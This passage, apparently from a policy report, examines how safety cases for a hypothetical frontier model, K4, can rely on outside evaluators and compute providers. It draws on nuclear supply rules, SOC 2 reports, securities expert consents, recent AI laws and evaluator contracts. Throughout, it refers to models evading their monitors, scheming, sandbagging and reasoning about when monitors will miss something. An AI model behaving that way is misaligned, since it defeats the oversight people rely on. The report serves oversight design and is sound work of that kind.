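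A supplier often can't tell whether a fault matters, because it doesn't know how purchasers use the part. In that case it has five working days to inform them, and they then judge for themselves. Evaluators of AI models would need a similar rule. Aldermoor might find a bug in its scoring code but be unable to tell whether the bug undermines Kestrin's argument, which it has never seen.

Part 21 also applies to people who only do testing. Its definition of "basic component", the term for a safety-related item, includes associated design, analysis, inspection, testing and consulting services, whoever performs them. A laboratory that runs a safety-related test for a reactor may therefore have to report to the government if the test turns out to be faulty.

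Companies pass the duty down the supply chain through procurement documents. Anyone subject to Part 21 must state in each procurement document they issue for a basic component, where applicable, that Part 21 applies. For example, a reactor company tells its pump maker that Part 21 applies, and the pump maker tells the firm that makes the motor.

The contract also largely determines what the duty covers. Part 21 defines supplying a component as being contractually responsible for it, and a deviation as a departure from what the procurement document required. If the buyer leaves a requirement out of that document, a supplier that doesn't meet it has no deviation to evaluate. This gives Kestrin a reason not to wait for legislators. A statute requiring cloud providers to report defects might achieve little for K4 unless the contract with Brackwater stated that the cluster must have no route to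 the internet.

Some of the smaller rules are just as useful. Suppliers must keep a record of who bought their basic components for ten years after delivery, so that they can identify and warn those customers. They must also display the regulations and their own reporting procedures where staff will see them, or at least post a notice explaining where to find these and whom to tell. Such a notice might reach an engineer at Brackwater who has never read a customer contract.

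The NRC enforces these requirements. It can inspect a supplier's records and premises, and it can fine a director who knowingly and consciously fails to report. Wilful violations can be crimes. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections that found problems with purchased items and services, including a 2024 inspection of Westinghouse, one of the oldest companies in the industry.

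But Part 21 is slow relative to the six months for which Kestrin plans to use K4. A supplier that used all the time allowed might not tell the NRC about a defect until almost ten weeks after discovery. "Discovery" means finishing the document that first identifies the problem, so a supplier that is slow to write that document has even longer.

### Buying from a supplier that has accepted no duty

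Many companies that make good valves or switches sell few of them to nuclear plants and don't want NRC inspectors in their factories. Part 21 exempts suppliers of such "commercial-grade" items. A nuclear plant can still use the items for safety purposes if somebody first puts them through a process called dedication.

The buyer or a specialist firm first identifies the item's critical characteristics, which are the features of its design, material and performance that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that it will perform its safety function. They then verify these characteristics after delivery through inspection, testing or analysis. If that isn't enough, they can survey the manufacturer's quality controls, watch parts of the production, or study how the item has performed in the past.

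The organisation that dedicates an item takes on the duty to evaluate and report its defects, and must keep records that others can audit. The NRC can take action against it if it fails to do so. The exemption therefore transfers the duty from the manufacturer to the organisation that vouched for the item, rather than removing it.

An item doesn't count as commercial grade, and so can't be dedicated, if a critical characteristic can't be verified because defects would only show up in inspections during manufacture. For a nuclear power plant, the buyer then needs a supplier with a full nuclear quality programme, who will also be subject to Part 21.

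Outside testing can also go through dedication. In 2010 the NRC inspected how Westinghouse had overseen and dedicated tests that Purdue University ran for the AP1000 reactor's shield building. Westinghouse had to show why its reactor design could rely on those tests.

Kestrin could do much the same with Aldermoor's test. The critical characteristics might be correct scoring code, enough access for the testers, and the ability to catch a model that was evading its monitors. Kestrin could check these by rerunning the scoring, reviewing its own access logs, and running the test on a model it had deliberately trained to misbehave. By analogy with Part 21, Kestrin would then also be responsible for looking for faults in the test and reporting them, so it could do without Aldermoor's warning only if it took on that work itself.

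Dedication won't work for Brackwater's future conduct, because that conduct isn't a characteristic of anything Brackwater has delivered. The nuclear rules therefore lead to much the same conclusion as the narrower rule for safety cases.

Strict requirements also reduce the number of suppliers. In a 2025 document on the NRC's website, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade body, describes a shortage of suppliers qualified under the only family of quality standards that the agency has endorsed for Appendix B. Established industrial suppliers are reluctant to build a second quality programme. A cloud provider with thousands of customers would probably be just as reluctant to set up a special regime for a few AI developers.

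The NRC proposed loosening the rules on 1 July 2026, according to Power Magazine. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let some applicants use another suitable industry standard instead of Appendix B if they dealt with any gaps. They would still have to write their quality requirements into procurement documents and audit their suppliers, but the NRC would withdraw its own oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". The proposal was not yet law in October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reported that a different rule was the first major reactor rule to become final under the same presidential order. If the proposal is adopted, more will depend on what buyers put in their contracts and how well they audit their suppliers.

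### SOC 2 reports on cloud services

If Kestrin asks Brackwater for evidence about its security, Brackwater will most likely send a SOC 2 report. This is an accountant's report on a service company's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures the company uses to keep its commitments to customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for these reports.

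The service company's management describes its system and signs a written attestation, which accountants call an assertion, that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. The accountant then examines the controls and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. If management won't sign the assertion, the accountant would normally have to withdraw.

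Suppose Brackwater leases its server hall from a landlord whose guards control the door. If Brackwater can't meet its commitments without the landlord's controls, accountants call the landlord a subservice organisation, and Brackwater can deal with it in two ways.

Under the inclusive method, Brackwater's description covers the landlord's relevant controls, and the accountant tests them. The landlord has to cooperate, and its management must sign an assertion about its part of the system. If the landlord refuses, Brackwater can't use this method, even if it knows a lot about the guards.

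Under the carve-out method, the report explicitly excludes the landlord's controls. Brackwater must describe what the landlord does, what kinds of controls it assumes the landlord has, and how it monitors the landlord, perhaps by visiting or by reading the landlord's own SOC 2 report. The accountant states in the opinion that it doesn't cover the landlord's controls. Carve-outs are common because a large supplier has little reason to let every customer's accountant examine its controls.

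Kestrin's claim that nobody can carry off a copy of K4 depends partly on physical security, which Brackwater's SOC 2 report expressly doesn't cover. Brackwater could have a clean report even if the landlord left the door unguarded, because the accountant didn't check the landlord's controls. To support the claim in a safety case, Kestrin would have to read the report's scope, find the carve-out, and get the landlord's own report or some other evidence.

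The report will also list the controls that customers have to run themselves, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave and protecting their own encryption keys. Accountants call these complementary user entity controls. Readers often skip this list, but the accountant's opinion assumes that customers have the controls in place. If Brackwater's report assumes that customers review their network settings after every maintenance notice, and nobody at Kestrin does, the report gives little support to the claim that K4 can't reach the internet. Kestrin should show in its safety case that it has each listed control in place.

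SOC 2 reports have other limits that matter for a safety case. The accountant measures Brackwater's controls against Brackwater's own commitments to customers, so if Brackwater never committed to keeping a cluster offline, a favourable opinion doesn't show that the cluster stayed offline. Brackwater also chooses which subjects the report covers beyond security. Kestrin would need a report that covers availability to support its claim that the monitors always run, and Brackwater may not have paid for one. The opinion can be favourable even if some individual tests failed, and those failures appear only in the detailed results. The accountant also restricts the report to readers who know the system well enough to understand it, and Kestrin may need permission to show it to whoever judges the safety case.

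Most importantly, the report covers the past. Kestrin might read in January about controls that the accountant last tested in September. Providers often cover the months since with a "bridge letter", in which management states that it knows of no important changes, but the accountant hasn't examined that statement. The inclusive method doesn't solve this either, because the landlord's assertion is a signed statement of fact and the landlord hasn't promised Kestrin that the guards will be there next month. Promises about the future have to come from contracts, which is why EU financial rules, for example, prescribe terms for banks' agreements with cloud providers.

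### Experts named in securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public generally has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Much of the information in the statement that investors care about comes from outsiders, such as the accountants who audited the company's figures or the engineers who estimated how much oil is in its fields.

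Section 7 of the Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to file an expert's written consent if its filing names the expert as having prepared or certified part of it, or a report for use in connection with it. As quoted by PwC, the accounting firm, the section covers accountants, engineers, appraisers and "any person whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him".

Under SEC Rule 436, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consents required in special cases*, if the company quotes or summarises an expert's report as such, the expert's consent must expressly cover the quotation or summary. The company also needs consent from people if it claims that they reviewed some information and that it relies on them as experts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consent to use of material incorporated by reference* also requires consent when the company refers to an expert's report in another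 document instead of including it.

Under a rule like this, Kestrin couldn't write "Aldermoor found that K4 rarely tries to evade its monitors" until Aldermoor had agreed to that sentence. Somebody at Aldermoor would read it and would probably notice that Aldermoor had tested an earlier version of K4, and so catch the overstatement before anyone relied on it. This seems to be the easiest protection to carry out in any of the four regimes, since it takes one email and a signature.

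Consenting also exposes experts to legal liability, which is why they read the document carefully before consenting. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained an important false statement or left out an important fact when it took effect. They generally don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue the company, its directors, the underwriters who sold the shares, and any expert who consented to be named, but the expert is liable only for its own part of the statement.

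An expert can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe that its part was true. Directors have an easier defence for the expert's part than for the rest of the filing. They must show that they did not think it false and had no reasonable grounds to think so, but not that they investigated it. The company has almost no defence. Consent therefore lets directors rely on the expert, and in exchange gives investors another party to sue.

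Like a SOC 2 assertion, this consent concerns what is true at a particular time, so an engineer who consents to a summary of an oil survey doesn't promise to survey the field again. But the liability gives experts a strong reason to check, before they sign, that nothing since their report has made it misleading.

Accountants face less legal liability for a review than for an audit. When an accountant reviews a company's interim figures, Rule 436 excludes the review report from the parts of the filing for which the accountant can be liable as an expert under section 11. The report must explain that a review is substantially less in scope than an audit. Most outside assessments of AI models are probably closer to a review. It would be unfair to hold the evaluator in a six-week pilot to the standard of a full audit, but a developer would mislead readers if it described the pilot in terms that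 suggest a full audit.

A company that can't get consent, or doesn't want to ask, has a few alternatives, the most important of which is to take responsibility for the conclusion itself. Under SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC, a company that attributes figures to its own management, and says that management considered or relied partly on an outside report, needs no consent for those figures. Kestrin could similarly write that it had concluded, after considering outside tests, that K4 rarely tries to evade its monitors. It would then have to defend the conclusion with its own evidence and couldn't use Aldermoor's name to make the claim more convincing.

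The SEC can also excuse a company from filing a consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application to dispense with consent* (1947), the company must show by sworn statement that getting the consent is impracticable or would cause undue hardship, and the SEC must agree before the registration statement takes effect.

In March 2002, Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, was falling apart after the collapse of its client Enron, and many companies it had audited might find nobody there to sign a consent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) let them file without Andersen's consent if they had made reasonable efforts to get it and clearly disclosed any resulting limits on what investors could recover. An AI evaluator could also go out of business, and small nonprofits do so more easily than a firm of Andersen's size. A developer whose evaluator had closed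 might keep citing the old finding but should disclose that the evaluator no longer exists to correct it or answer for it.

### Comparing the four regimes

| Regime | What the outside party gives | Who can enforce it | What the buyer can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | An agreement on safety work and reporting | The customer, if it is part of the contract | Use a part built on stated assumptions, and confirm each one |
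| US nuclear supply | Reports of defects, as a statutory duty | The NRC | Dedicate a commercial-grade item, and take over the reporting duty |
| SOC 2, inclusive method | A signed statement about its own controls | Nobody, because it contains no promise | Carve out the controls, and disclose this |
| US securities filings | Consent to the use of its name and findings | Nobody can compel it, but investors can sue an expert who gave it | Adopt the conclusion as its own |

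Only the car and nuclear regimes commit the outside party to future conduct, and both focus mostly on reporting. This fits the earlier argument about missed warnings.

None of the four is quite as strict as the flat ban considered earlier. Under each, a buyer whose supplier won't sign has an alternative, but must do more checking, accept more responsibility, or admit publicly that its account is incomplete. Kestrin's original draft would have failed under any of them because it made a promise on Brackwater's behalf and did none of these things.

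Dedication is better for safety than a carve-out because it requires somebody to verify the item, whereas a carve-out only requires disclosure. Disclosure works for SOC 2 because the reader can get the landlord's own report. It would be a weak substitute for verification in a safety case, because Kestrin can't support a top-level claim that K4 is safe to use while admitting that nobody knows whether the server hall is locked. If Kestrin carves out something that the argument needs, it has to supply the missing evidence or narrow the claim.

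### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

All four regimes assume that competent people know how to check the work. Engineers largely agree on the critical characteristics of a valve and how to measure them, but there is no agreed list for a test of whether a model will evade its monitors. A developer that tried to dedicate such a test might verify everything on its own list and still miss what mattered. Expert liability has the same difficulty, because an AI evaluator accused of a poor investigation would have little to cite except its own judgement, whereas an accountant can cite auditing standards.

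Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, and regard the lowest as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. A consent modelled on Rule 436 would still be worth having at the lowest level, but it would have to disclose how much of the finding depends on what the developer told the evaluator.

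AI also lacks an established profession of auditors. Licensed accountants issue SOC 2 reports, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors", similar to the Board, that could revoke accreditation. Until something like this exists, a developer can't treat an evaluator's name as proof of competence. The developer would do better to assess the evaluator's ability before giving it the work, as carmakers and nuclear operators must do with their suppliers, and to include that assessment in the safety case.

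The car industry's method for off-the-shelf parts works when the supplier can foresee which features of the surroundings will matter. With a frontier model, an evaluator may not know what to list. A model that behaved well in Aldermoor's test might behave differently once Kestrin connected it to a new tool, and the two companies might not have thought to include the tool in the test's assumptions. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole system from one component examined alone. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticize proposals to write a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. A careful list of assumptions still helps, but Kestrin would also have to test the assembled system.

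Models also change much faster than reactors or cars. A nuclear supplier can spend 60 days evaluating a deviation partly because the component will probably still be in the plant, unchanged, when the evaluation ends. Kestrin might train K4 three more times in that period. Brundage and colleagues recommend fresh reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks on things that change quickly. For K4, this would mean that Aldermoor consents only to a named version of the model, and that the deadlines for Aldermoor's and Brackwater's warnings are set in hours or days.

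## What AI laws and voluntary accords bind outside parties to do

Kestrin would have less to negotiate if a statute already required Aldermoor and Brackwater to report their mistakes, as American nuclear law requires of suppliers. Several governments have passed laws on frontier AI since 2024, but nearly all the duties in them fall on the developer. A few recent laws impose duties on auditors, and none imposes a duty on compute providers toward the frontier developers that rent their machines.

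In the United States, California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. New York and Illinois followed with similar acts. All three reserve their strictest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Suppose that Kestrin and K4 meet this test.

| Instrument | Who owes duties, and to whom | What evaluators owe | When it applies | Penalty |
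|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers, to the European Commission | Nothing directly | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers, to the state | Nothing | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Evaluators that seek state designation, to the state | An annual report | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of designation |
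| California AB 1405 | Auditors, to the state | Registration, independence, a signed report and ten years of records | From January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers, to the state | Nothing | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers, to the state | A competent audit and a signed report | Audits from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, on the developer only |
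| White House Accord | Nobody has a legal duty | Nothing | Signed in September 2026 | None |

### When a developer has to use an evaluator

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Developers can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show this some other way.

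Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models in addition to their own testing. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. It is also exempt if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

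Under the Code, evaluators qualify if they know the risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any confidential business information they need to see. The developer must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs or the model's answers without their permission. Confidentiality is the only promise the Code requires from evaluators, so Aldermoor could meet every condition without agreeing to tell Kestrin about a fault in its own test.

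The Code also forbids signatories to retaliate against outsiders for testing a released model or publishing what they find, as long as the outsiders follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A signatory can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which comes close to a safety case. In it, they must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Kestrin might list the opening of a route through Brackwater's outer network as one of these conditions. Signatories must also include any available reports from their external evaluators and explain why they chose those evaluators, or why they used none. However, the Act may not apply to K4 if Kestrin only uses the model internally.

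Illinois will be the first American state to make developers hire an auditor. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three acts. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes or copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

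A favourable audit might add little to Kestrin's safety case. The auditor assesses Kestrin's internal controls and checks whether Kestrin followed the act's rules on its frontier AI framework, the published document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The auditor could confirm that Kestrin tested K4 exactly as described in the framework without judging whether the test would catch a model that was evading its monitors.

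### What evaluators owe

The Illinois act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence, and produce a report that the lead auditor signs. But the act's penalties apply only to the developer, for example if it fails to have an audit done, and the act gives private parties no right to sue. New York's act also expressly rules out private suits, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. If an auditor did a bad job for Kestrin, Kestrin would have to rely on its contract with the auditor.

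California's AB 1405, which the governor signed in September 2026, binds auditors much more directly. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a registered auditor to:

- stay independent of the company, and not evaluate controls that it played a material part in designing or running;
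- disclose what it did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access;
- sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the act;
- keep the records behind its results for at least ten years.

The agency can investigate complaints and refer an auditor that breaks the rules to the attorney general. It can also remove the auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Auditors who work under both states' acts may face conflicting rules on records, because Illinois lets a developer forbid copies that California may require the auditor to keep.

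A covered audit assesses controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Aldermoor's test of whether K4 evades its monitors might qualify if Kestrin's framework relies on those monitors, but a test of whether K4 can write malware probably would not.

Even then, Aldermoor would not have to warn Kestrin about an error it discovered after signing its report. AB 1405 requires auditors to report changes to their registration details within 90 days, but that notice goes to the agency. Kestrin would need a contract to get the kind of warning that a nuclear supplier must give its customers within days.

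SB 813, signed on the same day, creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". According to the text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), the same agency must set the criteria by January 2028. It must also create procedures for suspending or removing a designated organisation that account for conflicts of interest, poor security and misrepresentations in audit reports. No developer has to hire one of these organisations. If somebody sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit that followed the act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which seems about the right weight for a safety case to give it too.

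A developer could reasonably cite an SB 813 designation as some evidence of an auditor's competence, since the agency will grant it for demonstrated expertise. Registration under AB 1405 is much weaker evidence, because the agency collects an auditor's details and procedures but doesn't test the auditor's skill. The agency must also state publicly that registration is not an endorsement.

### Why the laws hardly reach compute providers

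California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required companies running large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work promptly. These duties were meant to protect the public from dangerous customers, and would not have required Brackwater to keep K4's network closed or to tell Kestrin about a mistake.

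The laws that did pass leave the developer responsible for what its provider does. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model's physical infrastructure, even if the developer rents it. In Illinois, a developer must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". Kestrin can't meet either requirement properly without Brackwater's help, so it has a good reason to ask Brackwater for contract terms, but it has no legal power to insist on them.

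Incident-reporting deadlines have the same gap. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The EU Code allows five days from when the developer becomes aware of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. If a Brackwater technician copies K4 and Brackwater says nothing, neither deadline starts to run. In Illinois the theft might never become reportable, because unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

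Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the EU Code as model developers, not as cloud providers. A developer that rents machines from one of them therefore can't treat that company's signature as a promise about the rented cluster.

General cybersecurity law binds compute providers. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national law, cloud and data-centre companies must manage security risks and give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Where appropriate, they must also tell customers about significant incidents likely to affect their service. Theft of a customer's data would probably count as significant, but a network route that an engineer left open and nobody had yet used probably wouldn't, even though Kestrin would want to know about it.

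The AI Act requires suppliers of tools, services and components for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information and help they will provide. Some cloud services may fall under this rule. K4 isn't a high-risk system in this sense, but a similar rule for frontier models would at least force Kestrin and Brackwater to discuss who does what.

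### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, outside assessment, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The outside assessor is to be "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

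Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It also doesn't specify who counts as independent, how auditors should test, or whether anyone has to publish the results, so a company could meet its commitment by hiring an auditor and keeping the report private.

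At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit against. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but nobody can sue over a missed one.

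The Accord probably can't replace the Illinois audits either. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, but only if the federal rules on audits and incident reporting are roughly as strict as the state's own. The Accord doesn't mention incident reporting and has no detailed rules on audits. It suggests that Congress might one day turn its commitments into law. A developer planning for 2028 has reason to watch for this, because a federal statute could also override the state acts.

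### What a developer risks by overstating an outside party's role

California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. New York has a similar prohibition. Large developers also may not misstate how well they comply with their own frameworks. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties. Courts have had little chance to interpret these laws.

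Kestrin's draft sentence about Brackwater's 24-hour reports could break these rules, because it was untrue and would matter to anyone judging whether K4 was properly isolated. Kestrin might argue that the sentence had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but this argument looks weak if its own framework treats isolation as a safeguard against that risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

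Keeping the safety case private wouldn't necessarily help. The Illinois prohibition isn't limited to published documents, and large developers must regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Kestrin might repeat the sentence about Brackwater in one of these summaries.

California and Illinois both excuse a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Kestrin's head of safety may well have believed the sentence, but signing it without asking Brackwater was hardly reasonable. Kestrin could make this defence much more easily if it had each outside party approve the passage describing its role, as American securities rules require for experts.

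The risk of overstatement grows when a large developer releases a model to the public, because both states then require it to publish a report that includes how far third-party evaluators were involved. If Kestrin described a short test of an earlier version as a full evaluation of K4, it would be misstating something the law specifically requires it to disclose.

The state fines are small for large developers, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The European Commission can impose much larger fines, up to the maximum in the table, including on a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

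The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also bring a deception case against a developer. It would have to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. The FTC's endorsement guides add that advertisers may not distort an endorser's opinion by rewording it. A developer that advertised "Aldermoor found K4 safe" would be taking a clear risk, since Aldermoor only tested whether an earlier version evaded its monitors. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking a later order.

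Evaluators can also be liable for what they say about their own work. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, claimed to recheck its clients every year but skipped more than 1,000 of these checks. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. A firm that advertised nightly monitoring of AI models and stopped without saying so might face a similar case, though only the FTC could bring it.

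Whether the FTC could punish a company for breaking the White House Accord is much less certain. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats a suggestion that the FTC could, because the companies made their commitments publicly. The idea has some support, since the FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive since the 1990s. But most of those cases ended in settlements, so courts have rarely tested the theory. The FTC would also struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", because the Accord doesn't define the word. It would have a far stronger case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor.

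## Agreeing terms with an external evaluator

No law requires Aldermoor to warn Kestrin about a mistake in its own test, so Kestrin has to get that promise in a contract. Now is a good time to negotiate one, because Kestrin has trained K4 further since the first report and needs a new test anyway. The claim that K4 rarely tries to evade its monitors depends on several smaller claims about Aldermoor's work, for example that Aldermoor tested the right model and that its test would have caught a misbehaving model. Each term of the agreement should support one of these smaller claims.

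The terms of a few agreements are public. OpenAI published excerpts from its evaluator contracts in November 2025. A year later, some of the parties to its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire described the terms.

### Scope and model version

The scope term supports the claim that Aldermoor tested the system Kestrin's engineers will use. The name "K4" isn't precise enough, because Kestrin may have saved hundreds of checkpoints (snapshots of the model taken during training) under that name. The agreement should identify a single checkpoint, for instance by a digital fingerprint computed from its weights, so that Kestrin can later prove which one Aldermoor tested.

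Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, before its release in February 2026. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists the tested version as a "near-final checkpoint, representative of GPT-5.3-Codex". Anyone who cites the finding for the released model is relying on that description being accurate. The evaluator often doesn't know what changed after the checkpoint, but the developer does, so Kestrin should give Aldermoor a written attestation of any later changes and argue in its own safety case that they don't affect the finding.

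The scope should also cover the conditions under which the model is tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots. K4 edits files and runs commands under monitoring, so the agreement should list the tools, the instructions, the version of the monitors and the number of attempts.

The parties also need to agree on what kind of work the evaluator will do. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds: independent evaluations, in which outsiders apply their own methods; reviews of OpenAI's methods; and sessions in which subject experts try out a model and score its answers. It chose a review for gpt-oss, its models with freely downloadable weights. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious actor could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, and few outsiders had the infrastructure to run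 that experiment. It ran the experiment itself and had outside assessors criticise the methods and results over several weeks. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

A developer that cites a review like this can claim that outsiders examined its method, but not that they reproduced its result. Kestrin should still copy the practice of answering every recommendation in writing, since it can put the answers directly into the safety case.

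METR's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in that run and can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. METR's findings could be strong evidence about this run, but OpenAI would need further argument to apply them to the next one.

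### Access and time

A report that Aldermoor found no evasion means little unless its test could have detected evasion. The terms on access and time support the claim that the test would have done so.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it is assessing. OpenAI has given some evaluators versions of its models with fewer safeguards, early checkpoints, and the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons towards an answer. According to OpenAI, this text let evaluators identify scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) they might otherwise have missed. K4 could behave perfectly throughout a test while reasoning about when its monitors are likely to miss something. Aldermoor would need to read that reasoning and would need the monitors' records to see what they missed.

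Aldermoor also needs protection from Kestrin. If Kestrin stores the test questions and trains K4 on them, K4 may do well because it has already seen them. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", which means it doesn't keep their inputs or the model's answers. Kestrin should promise the same, and Aldermoor could enforce the promise as a party to the contract. Double-blind testing on attested hardware might one day make this promise unnecessary.

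The four agreements of November 2026 differ a lot in access and time:

| Evaluator | Length | Access | Contact with staff | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring records | Only staff whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI may request redactions; remarks by staff need a written attestation or independent proof |
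| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment evaluations, past transcripts, safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR | A first phase covering one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not in the list of access that OpenAI announced | OpenAI's general protocols |
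| Goodfire | A continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | OpenAI's general protocols |

Mother Jones called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. Some difference is reasonable, since examining a model's internals requires different access from reviewing a set of tests. But because the terms differ, readers can't infer anything about one evaluator's finding from another's terms.

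Many critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In October, METR had said that for experiments on unreleased models it wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi added that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

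OpenAI replied that assessors have deep access where it matters. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said assessors get "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company told NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. It also said they can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

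The critics seem right that OpenAI hasn't yet done what Altman promised. But METR may well have enough access to judge misbehaviour in one training run without reading any Slack messages, though it couldn't judge from the same records whether staff usually act on the monitors' alarms.

Interviews are the hardest kind of access to arrange. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale argued that outside researchers need to talk to employees because they "tell you what you're missing". An evaluator that only meets people chosen by the developer could miss problems the developer would rather not discuss.

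Employees may also be afraid to talk. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work as they had before. Whatever the merits of that dispute, Kestrin should put in writing what its staff may tell Aldermoor, and promise not to punish anyone for answering within those limits. Aldermoor could enforce that promise, but the employees probably couldn't unless the contract gave them the right to.

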